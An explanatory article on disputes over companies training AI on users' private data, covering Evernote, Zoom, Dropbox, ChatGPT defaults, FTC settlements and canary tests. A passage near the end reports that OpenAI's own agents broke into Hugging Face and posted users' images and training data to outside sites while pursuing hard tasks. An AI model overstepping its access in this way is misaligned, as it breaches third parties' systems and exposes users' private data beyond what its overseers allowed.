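# Public backlash against companies that say they may train AI models on private user data

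## What training on user data means

People have repeatedly protested when software companies published terms, settings or announcements that seemed to let them train artificial intelligence (AI) on customers' messages, files, code or posts. An early dispute, in 2016, was over the note-taking service Evernote, and such disputes have become common since 2023. They have involved video calls, file storage, workplace chat, design software, social networks and AI chatbots. Some companies withdrew the wording, some said users had misread it, and others kept the policy and pointed to a switch in the settings. Much of the argument has been about what the company meant to do with the data, because a company can store, scan and analyse a customer's file without training a model on it.

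Companies are turning to private user data now largely because the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT need vast amounts of human writing, and their developers have already collected most of what is on the public web. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) describe privately held data as the natural next source and observe that companies have been quietly changing their terms of service to get access to more of it.

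### One document, two uses

Suppose a woman uploads a letter from her doctor to a chatbot and asks for a summary in plain English. The service passes the letter to a model, a program whose output depends on billions of stored numbers called parameters. The model uses the letter and these parameters to calculate a likely next word, adds it to the answer, and repeats until the summary is complete. None of this changes the parameters. Running a finished model on a person's data is processing, which engineers call inference.

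The company may keep the conversation and add it to the text it uses to train its next model. During training, the computer takes a passage, predicts each word from the words before it, measures the error, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across the whole collection, which takes months for a commercial chatbot. Knodel and colleagues distinguish pretraining, which uses a broad mass of books, websites and code, from fine-tuning, which adjusts the resulting model on narrower material. They describe user conversations as a source for fine-tuning. Once the company has trained on the doctor's letter, the letter has had some influence, however slight, on the parameters that produce answers for everyone who uses the model.

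The user cannot tell which of these has happened, because the summary looks the same either way. The company can also decide later what to do with the conversation it has kept. Customers therefore have to trust the company's promise not to train on their data.

Companies also use conversations in ways that fall outside both definitions. ChatGPT's memory feature can keep a record of facts about a user and draw on them in later answers. It has its own setting, which OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* distinguishes from the training setting. Human review is separate too. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers may help check chats for safety even when the user has turned off the setting that allows training. Microsoft's privacy FAQ for its Copilot chatbot offers no way to refuse human review when the company suspects a breach of its rules. Refusing training therefore does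 not ensure that no stranger will read the doctor's letter.

Policies also differ in which data they cover. Customer content is what people put into a service, such as messages, files, calls, code and pages. Metadata is information about that content or its use, such as the time of a message or the size of a file. Interaction data is what people type into an AI feature, what it returns and how they respond. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) lists prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback among the interactions Facebook collects. The categories overlap when someone pastes a private file into a chat. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company excludes the raw content of linked services such as Google Drive from its training data, but may include anything the user copies from them into the conversation.

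### Shared models and predictive models

Training on a customer's data does not necessarily expose it to other customers. A law firm can pay for a model fine-tuned on its own contracts and open only to its own staff, so anything the model reproduces stays within the firm. A shared model uses the same parameters to answer every customer, so text from one account could in principle surface in another. Knodel and colleagues emphasize this risk and conclude that training a shared model on end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, is incompatible with the encryption. They think processing such messages may be compatible if it happens on the user's own device where possible, no third party can see or use the content, and the content serves only that user's requests.

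The kind of model also matters. Companies trained models on customer activity long before chatbots existed. Predictive models rank, sort or choose among things that already exist, for example by ordering search results, suggesting emoji or flagging spam. Generative models compose new text, images or code. A generative model can therefore reproduce a sentence from somebody's email, while a spam filter can only classify the email as spam or not.

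Google makes a similar distinction for Workspace, its suite of office applications. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the company says it may use anonymised or aggregated signals, such as an accepted spelling suggestion or a spam report, to improve features like spam protection and autocomplete. It also says it does not use Workspace data without permission to train the generative models that power systems outside Workspace. This wording leaves open whether Google may train models within Workspace on that data. Autocomplete is also close to the generative models covered by the promise, because it writes words.

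### Why training alarms people more than storage

A company that stores a file can limit who opens it and delete it on request. Once the company has trained a model on the file, it has much less control over who can see the contents and whether they can be deleted.

Models sometimes repeat passages of their training data, which researchers call memorisation. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues, treats it as established that language models memorise and repeat personal data, sometimes by accident and sometimes because an attacker has extracted it. It adds that attackers have consistently got round companies' safeguards. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models do not store text like a database and cannot consult the original data after training. Microsoft likewise describes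 training as a way to capture general relationships in language, as opposed to specific conversations. Yet Microsoft also says it tests its models and filters their output to stop them reproducing training data, and Anthropic says it trains its chatbot, Claude, to withhold personal data even when someone asks for it. Both accounts can be true, because a model may consist mostly of general patterns and still reproduce some passages.

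How often a private chat resurfaces this way is much harder to establish, and King and colleagues give no rate. They consider it practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data, which makes the risk to a particular person hard to estimate. They cite research suggesting only that the risk is above zero. They also warn that the breadth of personal data in training lets models draw inferences about people who have never used them, a harm that can occur even if a model never repeats its training data.

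Removal is difficult for a related reason. Deleting the doctor's letter from a server does not change the model's parameters. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that turning training off keeps a user's future conversations out of training and stored ones out of later training runs, but the data remains in models already trained and in training that has already begun. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will be kept out of training after a user opts out. King and colleagues count three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete their algorithms along with the personal data behind them, but none of those companies was a large developer of language models.

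Companies usually respond to these worries by de-identifying the data, which means removing names and other direct identifiers before using it. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data, and blurs faces in images. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. These steps reduce the risk but do not eliminate it, because details in a conversation can identify its author. For example, a chat about an HIV diagnosis may reveal how the person caught the virus, while a form might record only the diagnosis. King and colleagues cite press interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and regularly saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

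### How companies obtain permission

Permission to train on user data can come from several places. Terms of service are the contract a person accepts to use a service. They often include a licence over the person's content, since a company needs legal permission to copy a file before it can store or display it. A broadly worded licence may cover training without mentioning it. A privacy policy is the company's statement of what personal data it collects and how it uses that data. Settings pages contain any controls for turning training on or off, and a business customer may have a negotiated contract that overrides the rest.

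Working out the combined effect of a company's policies is laborious. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to establish what six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) did with chat data. OpenAI's practices were spread over at least six documents. For nearly every company, the researchers found practices in a help page or product notice that were missing from the main privacy policy. Amazon disclosed AI training only in the interface of its Nova chatbot, not in its privacy policy. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the smaller documents around it.

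Under an opt-in rule, a company uses data only if the user agrees, while under an opt-out rule it uses the data unless the user refuses. Since most people leave defaults alone, the choice of rule largely determines how many take part. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training Made by Big Tech* (2026) makes the weaker demand that people should always be able to refuse. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make refusal feel selfish. *Good Luck Opting Out*, an audit by the US privacy group EPIC, found eight manipulative design patterns across 38 companies' opt-out processes, including confusing language and multiple separate forms. The audit covered the sale and sharing of personal data, so it applies to AI training only by analogy.

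Business customers seldom face this choice, because their plans usually exclude training from the start. Part of the reason is legal. When a firm buys access to Claude, Anthropic acts as a data processor, handling personal data on behalf of the customer, who remains the controller and is responsible for how the data is used. Microsoft cites the varying compliance requirements of its commercial customers. Bargaining power probably matters too. A hospital or bank holds confidential information about other people, has lawyers to read the contract and can take a large order elsewhere, while an individual can only accept the terms or leave. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which businesses get protection by default and consumers must seek it out, if it is available to them at all.

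### Defaults in late 2026

Large American chatbot companies now normally train on consumer conversations by default. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers in their study appeared to do so, after Anthropic dropped its opt-in rule in 2025. They based this conclusion for Amazon on a notice in the Nova interface about improving "our services, including AI models", but their own comparison table marks Amazon as "Not Specified". The companies' pages from 2026 show the same pattern for OpenAI, Google and, with some complications, Microsoft. Anthropic presents its setting as the user's choice to allow training. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI among its training data, and the fact-checker PolitiFact found in November 2025 that people who used Meta's chatbot or posted publicly on its platforms could not opt out.

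| Chatbot | Trains on consumer chats by default | How to refuse | Outside training by default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans; developer access (API); temporary chats | OpenAI |
| Claude | Yes, on Free, Pro and Max | Turn off the model-improvement setting | Incognito chats; business plans and API have separate terms | King and colleagues; Anthropic |
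| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Temporary chats; live audio and video; work and school accounts may have separate terms | King and colleagues; Google |
| Copilot, app before August 2026 | Yes, for most signed-in adults | Turn off training on text and voice conversations | Work accounts; Microsoft 365 apps; users under 18; six countries | Microsoft |
| Meta AI | Yes | No opt-out | Private messages | King and colleagues; PolitiFact |
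| Nova, May 2025 | Probably | None stated | None stated | King and colleagues |

The date matters for Microsoft's row because the company released a new Copilot app on 18 August 2026, and it notes that its older instructions on training apply only to the previous version. The older rules also did not divide users neatly into consumers and businesses, since they exempted people with Personal or Family subscriptions from training when they used Copilot inside Word or Outlook.

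Most of these services make exceptions when a user opts out of training. If a user who has opted out on ChatGPT clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI says it may train on the entire conversation. Feedback on Gemini can include the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic may use conversations that its safety systems flag, including to train models for its safeguards team. OpenAI reserves a similar right to use sessions in Daybreak, one of its "Trusted Access" programs for sensitive work, even if the user has turned training off. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for training on the user's wider coding environment, which the ChatGPT setting does not change.

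Companies also change their terms. When King and colleagues read Microsoft's policies in May 2025, the company excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. A year later, it included uploaded images and files after de-identifying them. Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, tracked policy changes through 2025 and found large companies collecting more data for AI training, with different rules for different regions. Under Copilot's older terms, for example, Microsoft trained on no user data from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, while users elsewhere had to opt out.

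## Evernote and Zoom: new terms withdrawn after protest

Evernote, which stores people's notes online, announced a new privacy policy in December 2016 and withdrew it within days. The company was adding machine learning to pick out the notes and features most relevant to each user. To make sure the software worked, it planned to let some employees "exercise oversight of machine learning technologies applied to account content", according to Tom's Guide's *Evernote's New Privacy Policy Will Let Employees Spy on You*. Those employees would have read some customers' notes.

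According to Evernote's help page, quoted in *Evernote Privacy Policy* (2016), data scientists would see random snippets without knowing whose they were, and software would mask any personal information it recognised. Users could opt out of these checks, but not of staff access for other reasons, such as troubleshooting. 9to5Mac pointed out that Evernote had allowed such access for some time, so some of the alarm was about an old rule that people had only just noticed.

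Steve Kovach, a journalist who kept interviews with anonymous sources in Evernote, took little comfort in the masking of names. "This is bad," he wrote in a post collected in SiliconANGLE's *Evernote backtracks on privacy policy* (2016).

Chris O'Neill, Evernote's chief executive, defended the policy on 15 December but said the announcement had been poorly communicated. That evening the company dropped the change, which was due to take effect on 23 January 2017. O'Neill told Fortune (2016) that customers "let us know that we messed up". Evernote's new post, quoted by Android Authority, promised that no employee would read notes for machine learning unless the user opted in. The company kept the machine learning, so software would still analyse notes. It had not made clear whether it would train models on them or only have staff check the results.

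Evernote apologised for "the poor communication" in a later notice to users, reproduced by API Evangelist (2017). But the main objection was that strangers could read people's notes unless they opted out, which better communication would not have addressed. Evernote addressed it by making the rule opt-in.

### Zoom's clauses of March 2023

Zoom, which was widely used for work and school during the pandemic, faced a much larger protest in August 2023. It had rewritten its online terms of service at the end of March, but hardly anyone noticed for four months. According to the British fact-checkers Full Fact in *Can Zoom use your meetings to train AI?* (2023), an archived copy of the terms from 31 March does not mention AI, while copies from 2 April onwards mention it twice.

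Section 10.2 covered "Service Generated Data", a kind of metadata consisting of technical readings from the software, records of which features people use, and diagnostic reports. Customers agreed that Zoom could use this data for any lawful purpose, including to train and tune models.

Section 10.4 dealt with customer content, which included the sound, video, chat and files of a meeting. Customers granted Zoom a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable" licence. Zoom could therefore keep using the material indefinitely, pay nothing for it and pass its rights to other companies. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT governance and security, published the clause in full with a commentary by Safia Kazi. It listed the purposes in three parts:

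- to provide and support the service;
- to develop and improve Zoom's products, with "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" among the activities named;
- to do anything permitted under section 10.3, which covered Zoom's other uses of data.

The list included the word "training" without specifying what Zoom would train. Because it appeared alongside "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", the natural reading was that Zoom could train models on what people said and showed in their calls. Section 10.4 contained no opt-out and did not require Zoom to ask users first.

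### The protest and the first rewrite

On 6 August the technology site Stack Diary published *Zoom's updated Terms of Service permit training AI on user content* (Ivanovs, 2023), in which its lead editor, Alex Ivanovs, quoted both clauses and concluded that Zoom could train on customer content without offering an opt-out. He based part of this argument on section 10.2, which did not cover the content of calls, but section 10.4 was enough to support it. Users of the forum Hacker News discussed the story, and the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman shared it on X. A post on X by the writer Ted Gioia passed two million views within about a day, according to VentureBeat.

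Facebook posts overstated Zoom's terms, saying they forced users to let AI train on all their data, including facial recognition, "unconditionally and irrevocably". Section 10.4 did not mention facial recognition, and Zoom had added a restriction on training before the posts appeared.

On 7 August, Zoom's chief product officer, Smita Hashim, responded with a blog post explaining what the company had meant by each clause. In the original version, she said that usage data helped Zoom balance the load on its data centres, and that it needed the licence over content to record meetings or stream webinars on YouTube without disputes about rights. As an example of machine learning, she cited software that scanned webinar invitations for spam and fraud.

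These are ordinary reasons for a licence, and most involve only processing. They explain the first part of section 10.4 much better than the second. Zoom could already record, stream and scan calls under its right to provide and support the service, so it did not need a further right to use them for marketing or to improve its other products. Knobbe Martens, an American law firm, also concluded that the clause went beyond the licence a company typically needs to host a service.

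Hashim also promised in the post that Zoom did not train its models on audio, video or chat "without customer consent". Later that day the company added a similar sentence to section 10.4, stating that, "notwithstanding the above", Zoom would not train AI models on such content "without your consent".

### A promise and a permission

Zoom had to change the contract because Hashim's blog post described only what the company did, and section 10.4 still set out what customers had agreed to let it do. Knobbe Martens found nothing in the terms that made the licence optional or dependent on a customer opting in. Mauricio Uribe, a lawyer at the firm, told Axios for *Terms-of-service land grab* that reassurances "can change on the fly", but "the rights are already there". Zoom could therefore have dropped its promise later and begun training under the permission customers had already given.

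The privacy blog FunnyMonkey made the same criticism of Zoom's screenshots, which showed where customers could turn AI features on and off. A company can redesign a settings page without telling anyone, so the blog asked Zoom to write the choice into its terms. *What Zoom's AI Blunder Can Teach Us About Future Threats to Privacy*, published by Private Internet Access, quotes section 15 of those terms, which also let Zoom alter its "guides, statements, policies, and notices" with or without notice. For example, Zoom rewrote Hashim's (2023) post, *How Zoom's terms of service and practices apply to AI features*, on 11 August 2023 and again in February 2024, and the post no longer explains the disputed clauses.

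Companies still face some pressure to keep a public promise. Katie Gardner, a lawyer interviewed by VentureBeat, noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had recently taken action against Amazon and the camera company Ring over their notices to users about training, and had required both to delete models. Customers can also leave. Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive, wrote that any company training on customer content without consent would be "out of business overnight". But these pressures work only if someone finds out that the company has broken its promise.

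Zoom's record made people less willing to trust it. Gizmodo's *Zoom Contradicts Its Own Policy About Training AI on Your Data* reports that in 2021 the company agreed to pay $85 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, shared user data with Google and Facebook without telling customers. In *Zoom Can Spy on Your Calls*, the security writer Schneier (2023) argued against depending on goodwill at all, because protecting people's rights is not the job of a for-profit company.

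Gardner offered a more charitable explanation of why Zoom had changed its terms so quietly. Companies need to notify users of material changes if they want to enforce them, so Zoom may have thought it was only spelling out rights it already had. If so, Zoom was not trying to slip the change past its customers, but the permission they protested would have existed before the new terms.

### Who consented

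The meaning of the sentence Zoom added on 7 August depended on whom "your" referred to. Zoom's contract is with its customer, the person or organisation that accepts the terms, but many people in a meeting are guests with no account. Axios' *Zoom CEO admits mistake as terms-of-service changes raise AI fears* (2023) reported doubts about whether one person could consent for a whole meeting or an entire organisation.

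The question was a practical one because Zoom was already asking for permission to train. It was offering a free trial of two generative features: Meeting Summary, which summarised calls, and Team Chat Compose, which drafted messages. The process had three steps:

1. An account owner or administrator turned a feature on. Zoom left both features off by default.
2. The owner or administrator decided whether to share data with Zoom for product improvement. Gizmodo found that Zoom had ticked this box in advance, so sharing was opt-out for anyone who had turned the feature on.
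3. When a meeting began, the other participants saw a notice that the account owner "may allow" Zoom to use their input and the AI's output for purposes "including model training". They could click "Leave Meeting" or "Got it".

Participants had no option to refuse and stay in the call. The word "may" also meant they could not tell whether the owner had agreed to share their data. Someone at a job interview or a compulsory staff meeting could hardly leave, and FunnyMonkey warned that hosts often have power over the people they invite. The same problem arises when an employer accepts terms for its staff, as the later dispute over Slack showed.

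Kazi criticised Zoom for blurring the difference between using an AI feature and agreeing to training. Hashim's post answered questions about training largely by explaining how to turn the features on. Kazi also raised the case of medical appointments on Zoom. Hashim had promised not to train on protected health information without consent, but that consent would have come from the clinic, not the patient.

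Separate contracts gave hospitals and universities some protection. Boise State University's *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023) told staff and students that the university's agreement took precedence over the online terms and that the university had no plans to opt in. Such contracts did not help staff who joined a call hosted by someone else. The University of California advised its people to ask the host to turn off Meeting Summary and urged them to leave if the host refused, according to UC Davis' *UCOP Guidance on Zoom Artificial Intelligence Features*. NNEDV's *Leave the Meeting* mainly advised advocates who support victims of abuse to leave.

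### The August settlement and the evidence on training

The protest continued after the first rewrite. The campaign group Fight for the Future said it was "not convinced" and launched a petition. Futurism reported that Chris Hart, a lawyer at Foley Hoag, asked whether Zoom could still use call transcripts, whiteboards, polls and shared documents despite the restriction on audio, video and chat.

On 8 August Yuan blamed the March changes on a "process failure". In his full statement, reproduced on Washington State University's page *Zoom Terms of Service Explained*, he said that several customers had opted in to sharing content but Zoom had not trained on any of it. He then promised that Zoom would never train on customers' communications, with or without consent.

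Zoom gave Full Fact the same account. A spokesperson said that Zoom had not trained its models on customers' calls, chats or shared files before 11 August, and that the two AI features relied on data it had bought, created or found in the public domain. No outsider has confirmed this by inspecting Zoom's systems, but the critics argued from the wording of the contract and offered no evidence that training had taken place. Most likely, Zoom had permission to train and had begun collecting consent but had not started training, though users had good reason to think that it might train on their calls.

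On 11 August Zoom replaced section 10 with a simpler version. It removed the earlier references to AI and added a statement that it does not train its own or anyone else's AI models on audio, video, chat, shared screens, attachments or other "communications-like" content. Its examples of such content are whiteboards, poll results and reactions. The new wording answered most of Hart's questions, although it does not name transcripts, which count as customer content under Zoom's definition and probably fall within "communications-like". More importantly, Zoom removed the exception for consent, so a host could no longer agree to training on behalf of everyone in the call.

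Zoom still has a perpetual licence to customer content, but only for permitted uses such as providing the service, following the customer's instructions and obeying the law. The ban on training does not cover service-generated data, which Zoom says it owns. The ban's wording is also weaker than Yuan's "never", because "does not use" describes only the company's current practice, and Zoom reserves the right to amend its terms.

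Zoom has not used that right to bring training back. The sentence was still in Zoom's online terms in August 2026. *Zoom Terms of Service* (2026), a page from the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas, records no change to the terms in its captures up to 21 October 2026, and they are still dated 11 August 2023.

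## Dropbox: a denial that users did not believe

Four months after the protest over Zoom's terms, users of the file-storage service Dropbox found that a setting named "Third-party AI" was already switched on in their accounts. The writer Winifred Burton posted about it on Bluesky on 12 December 2023, and Karla Ortiz, a frequent critic of AI, raised it on X, according to Slashdot's *Dropbox Spooks Users With New AI Features That Send Data To OpenAI*. Many people concluded that Dropbox was giving their files to OpenAI to train its models.

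Dropbox had denied this next to the switch itself, where it promised that its outside partners would never train "their internal models" on customers' data and would delete the data within 30 days. The switch controlled features that summarised a file on request or answered questions about a person's files. To answer a question, the software searches the files for relevant passages and sends them with the question to OpenAI's model, which uses them to write a reply. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, processes the data without training the model on it.

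Drew Houston, Dropbox's chief executive, apologised on X the next day for the confusion and wrote that neither this setting nor any other "automatically or passively sends any Dropbox customer data" to an outside AI service. One commenter on Slashdot called this "weasel words", because the wording implied that Dropbox did send data when somebody used a feature. Dropbox had never hidden that, but a person who clicked a button to summarise a contract might not have realised that the contract was going to another company. A second commenter noted that Houston had not offered to turn the setting off by default. It was already off by default in the European Economic Area and the UK, and possibly in Canada, according to *The ‘A.I.’ Trust Crisis*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy.

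Dropbox's wording made the fear easier to understand. Its published AI principles said it would not train AI models on customer data "without consent", the same qualification Zoom had used and then dropped. In *The AI trust crisis*, Simon Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, asked whether the switch in his account, which he had never touched, meant that he had consented. He thought it did not, but could see why so many people thought otherwise. He blamed confusing wording and the vagueness of "consent" when everyone accepts terms they have not read.

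Dropbox's promise also depended on OpenAI keeping its own. Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI trained by default on data that businesses sent through its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reports that OpenAI introduced a 30-day limit on keeping the data at the same time. "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data," its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that May, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*. The rule that protected Dropbox's customers was therefore nine months old. Critics offered no evidence that OpenAI had broken it.

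### The microphone comparison

Willison thought Dropbox had built sensible features and explained them moderately well, but that this was not good enough for a company that holds so many private files. He doubted that a better explanation would have reassured users, because people did not believe OpenAI. He compared their suspicion to the long-standing belief that Facebook listens through phone microphones to target ads.

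He thinks the microphone theory is false, and gives several reasons:

- Phone operating systems do not let apps use the microphone invisibly.
- Researchers can inspect what a phone sends to Facebook.
- Transcribing the speech of so many people would be extremely expensive.
- Facebook denies it, and being caught in a lie would do enormous damage to its reputation.
- Too many employees would have to know and keep quiet.
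- Facebook already has cheaper and better ways to target advertisements.

Coincidence explains the rest. A person sees thousands of Facebook advertisements a year, and almost none match a recent conversation, but sooner or later one will. Willison had tried for years to talk people out of the theory, but these arguments made no difference to anyone who had seen such a match, because it looked like proof to them.

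Users have no comparable experience of AI training. Willison described models as black boxes built in secret, and said outsiders cannot learn what the training data was or how it influences the result. People are left with "vibes", which he thought were bad. He could not tell whether snippets of a private document pasted into ChatGPT might be shown to other users after the next update, because OpenAI had not explained how it used conversations to improve its models.

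Willison also worried about the harm of believing a false accusation. If people assume that companies lie about privacy and get away with it, they may stop being outraged when a company really does lie. They may also give up useful tools for no reason. He proposed that AI companies explain how they train their models, much as large platform companies publish detailed reports after an outage to regain customers' trust.

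The comparison with the microphone theory helps explain how suspicion spreads, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the suspicion about Dropbox. Willison's technical arguments against the microphone theory depend on checks that outsiders can make, such as monitoring a phone. Outsiders have no equivalent check for training, because a Dropbox file travels from one company's servers to another's. AI developers also have a stronger motive, since they want more text to train on, while Facebook has little use for recorded speech. The risk to OpenAI's reputation and the difficulty of keeping a secret among many employees still make secret training on Dropbox files unlikely, but users have to take both on trust.

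### Whether users had reason for mistrust

Several writers agreed with Willison about the crisis and blamed the companies for it. Werdmuller (2023), in *The AI trust crisis*, called the public's mistrust "well-earned". He cited the scraping of material that companies would ordinarily have to license, the industry's dramatic stories about the dangers of AI, and the previous month's turmoil on OpenAI's board around Altman. These are reasons to think poorly of OpenAI, but none involves breaking a promise to a customer about private files.

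A post on Pixel Envy attributed the mistrust to decades of deregulation and corporate misconduct. It supported Willison's call for more disclosure but said this would probably not be enough, since people also reject the strong evidence against the microphone theory. It called for a comprehensive privacy law to reassure people about unfounded rumours and let the authorities investigate well-founded ones.

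The best evidence for the sceptics comes from three cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. All three were public before the Dropbox dispute.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses. It had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But the feature was on by default for most users, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. The FTC also said Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, the company paid no fine but had to delete those photos,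 the face data it had taken without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

Ring, an Amazon-owned maker of doorbell and home security cameras, settled with the FTC in May 2023. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had trained algorithms on the videos without consent. Until 2018, according to the FTC, Ring's only notice was in its terms and privacy policy, where it claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development". Many companies' terms contain similar phrases. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

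On the same day, the FTC announced a $25 million settlement with Amazon over Alexa, its voice assistant. The FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to fully carry out parents' deletion requests. It said the recordings gave Amazon valuable data for training Alexa to understand children. The order made Amazon delete certain recordings and barred it from training on data that users had asked it to delete. The payment equaled less than half an hour of Amazon's 2022 sales, which were about $514 billion.

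Amazon denied breaking the law in both cases, and because all three companies settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The cases concerned systems that recognise faces, scenes and speech, not generative models. Even so, the allegations show that the fear behind the Dropbox protest was plausible. Two of the cases also involved broken promises to delete data, and Dropbox's users were relying on a promise to delete their data within 30 days.

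A company can also be forced to keep data it had planned to delete. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted, including output from private chats, as possible evidence in a lawsuit by The New York Times. Willison (2025) reported that the judge lifted the order that October, except for logs already saved and accounts the newspaper had flagged. Keeping the logs did not put them into training, but it meant that OpenAI did not fully control when it deleted user data.

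### ChatGPT in September 2026

Distrust of OpenAI flared again in September 2026, this time over ChatGPT, where the company openly trains on user data by default. On 8 September it announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether private material from Codex had played a role. OpenAI replied that it had not accessed the two men's specific data, but that, "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

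Andreas Thom, a mathematician whose published work OpenAI had drawn on for another result, raised the same question about his conversations with ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI, in its reply to him, addressed direct access to his chats but not whether their content had entered the training data, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. Thom objected that de-identification removes a mathematician's name but leaves the idea. He said he had not opted out until late June, so OpenAI's published rules would have allowed it to train on his earlier chats. In *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, Popular AI (2026) found no evidence proving that the Navier–Stokes researchers' private work had trained the model. Altman said the approaches in the two proofs appeared to be different.

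Many people then checked their settings. On Hacker News, one user reported turning off "Improve the model for everyone", noting the date, and later finding it on again. Others said the same, including one who had turned it off the week before and another who found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected these reports along with contrary ones from users, several in the European Union, whose setting had stayed off for months or years.

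OpenAI offers two ways to opt out of training, a switch in the app and a request through its privacy portal. The developer Edoardo Contente complained that this made it seem as if OpenAI could train on the data of someone who had used only the switch. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called that "flatly false", and either method is enough according to the company's documentation. An OpenAI employee told the forum that the company took great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports that the switch had turned itself back on.

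Nobody has established whether the cause was a deliberate reset, a software fault, a lapsed subscription that restored the defaults, or a user's faulty memory. OpenAI says in *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* that the choice is tied to the account rather than the device, so updating the app should not change it. If the setting did turn back on, OpenAI's rules would have allowed it to train on the user's new conversations. The reports do not show whether it trained on any of them, and the users have no way to find out.

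### The leaked images

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so a visitor needed the address to find the images. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. OpenAI had the hosts remove most of the images and was still trying to get the rest removed.

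*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents working in OpenAI's research environment sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services. OpenAI found the leak during a review that followed a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes that break-in to models resorting to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

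Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, explain that the agents could reach the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training. The company first removes metadata, names and contact details, but three people familiar with its practices told them that this process may miss identifying information, which could then leak while a model is working. A face alone can also identify someone in a photograph. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents posted them.

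The leak confirms that users' images were in the data OpenAI held for training. The agents copied stored files and did not reproduce them from a model's parameters, so this was not memorisation. By OpenAI's account, all the images came from users who had left training on, so the leak does not show that it ignored an opt-out. The harm to these users came from a copy OpenAI kept for training, which deleting the original chat would not necessarily have removed. Four days later, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) presented the leak as a reason to opt out of training on the major chatbots.

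### Checking a promise not to train

An outside auditor could check much of what Dropbox's users had to take on trust. Pixel Envy proposed auditing the whole chain, including whether OpenAI really deletes a summarised document within a month. The post compared this with deleting the token that links two web services, after which the user can be confident that the connection has ended. To check claims about training, the auditor would need records of what Dropbox sent, what OpenAI stored, and which data stores supplied the training set.

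An audit would have to cover the point where data enters the collection. OpenAI could not rule out a contribution from the mathematicians' data, probably in part because de-identified text no longer carries a link to the account it came from, and an auditor who arrived after de-identification would face the same problem. An audit would also be limited by the quality of the company's records. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", and Seetharaman and colleagues report that outside researchers found many of the incidents before the company did. An executive could therefore make a false denial in good faith.

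Users can run a cruder test themselves by planting a unique invented phrase, known as a canary, in their conversations and later asking a new model to complete it. If the model does, the text almost certainly reached its training data. If it doesn't, the user learns little, because models don't retain most text that appears only once in training, and companies may filter out strange strings. A canary would probably also miss training that uses conversations without teaching the model to predict their words, such as using people's ratings to score answers.

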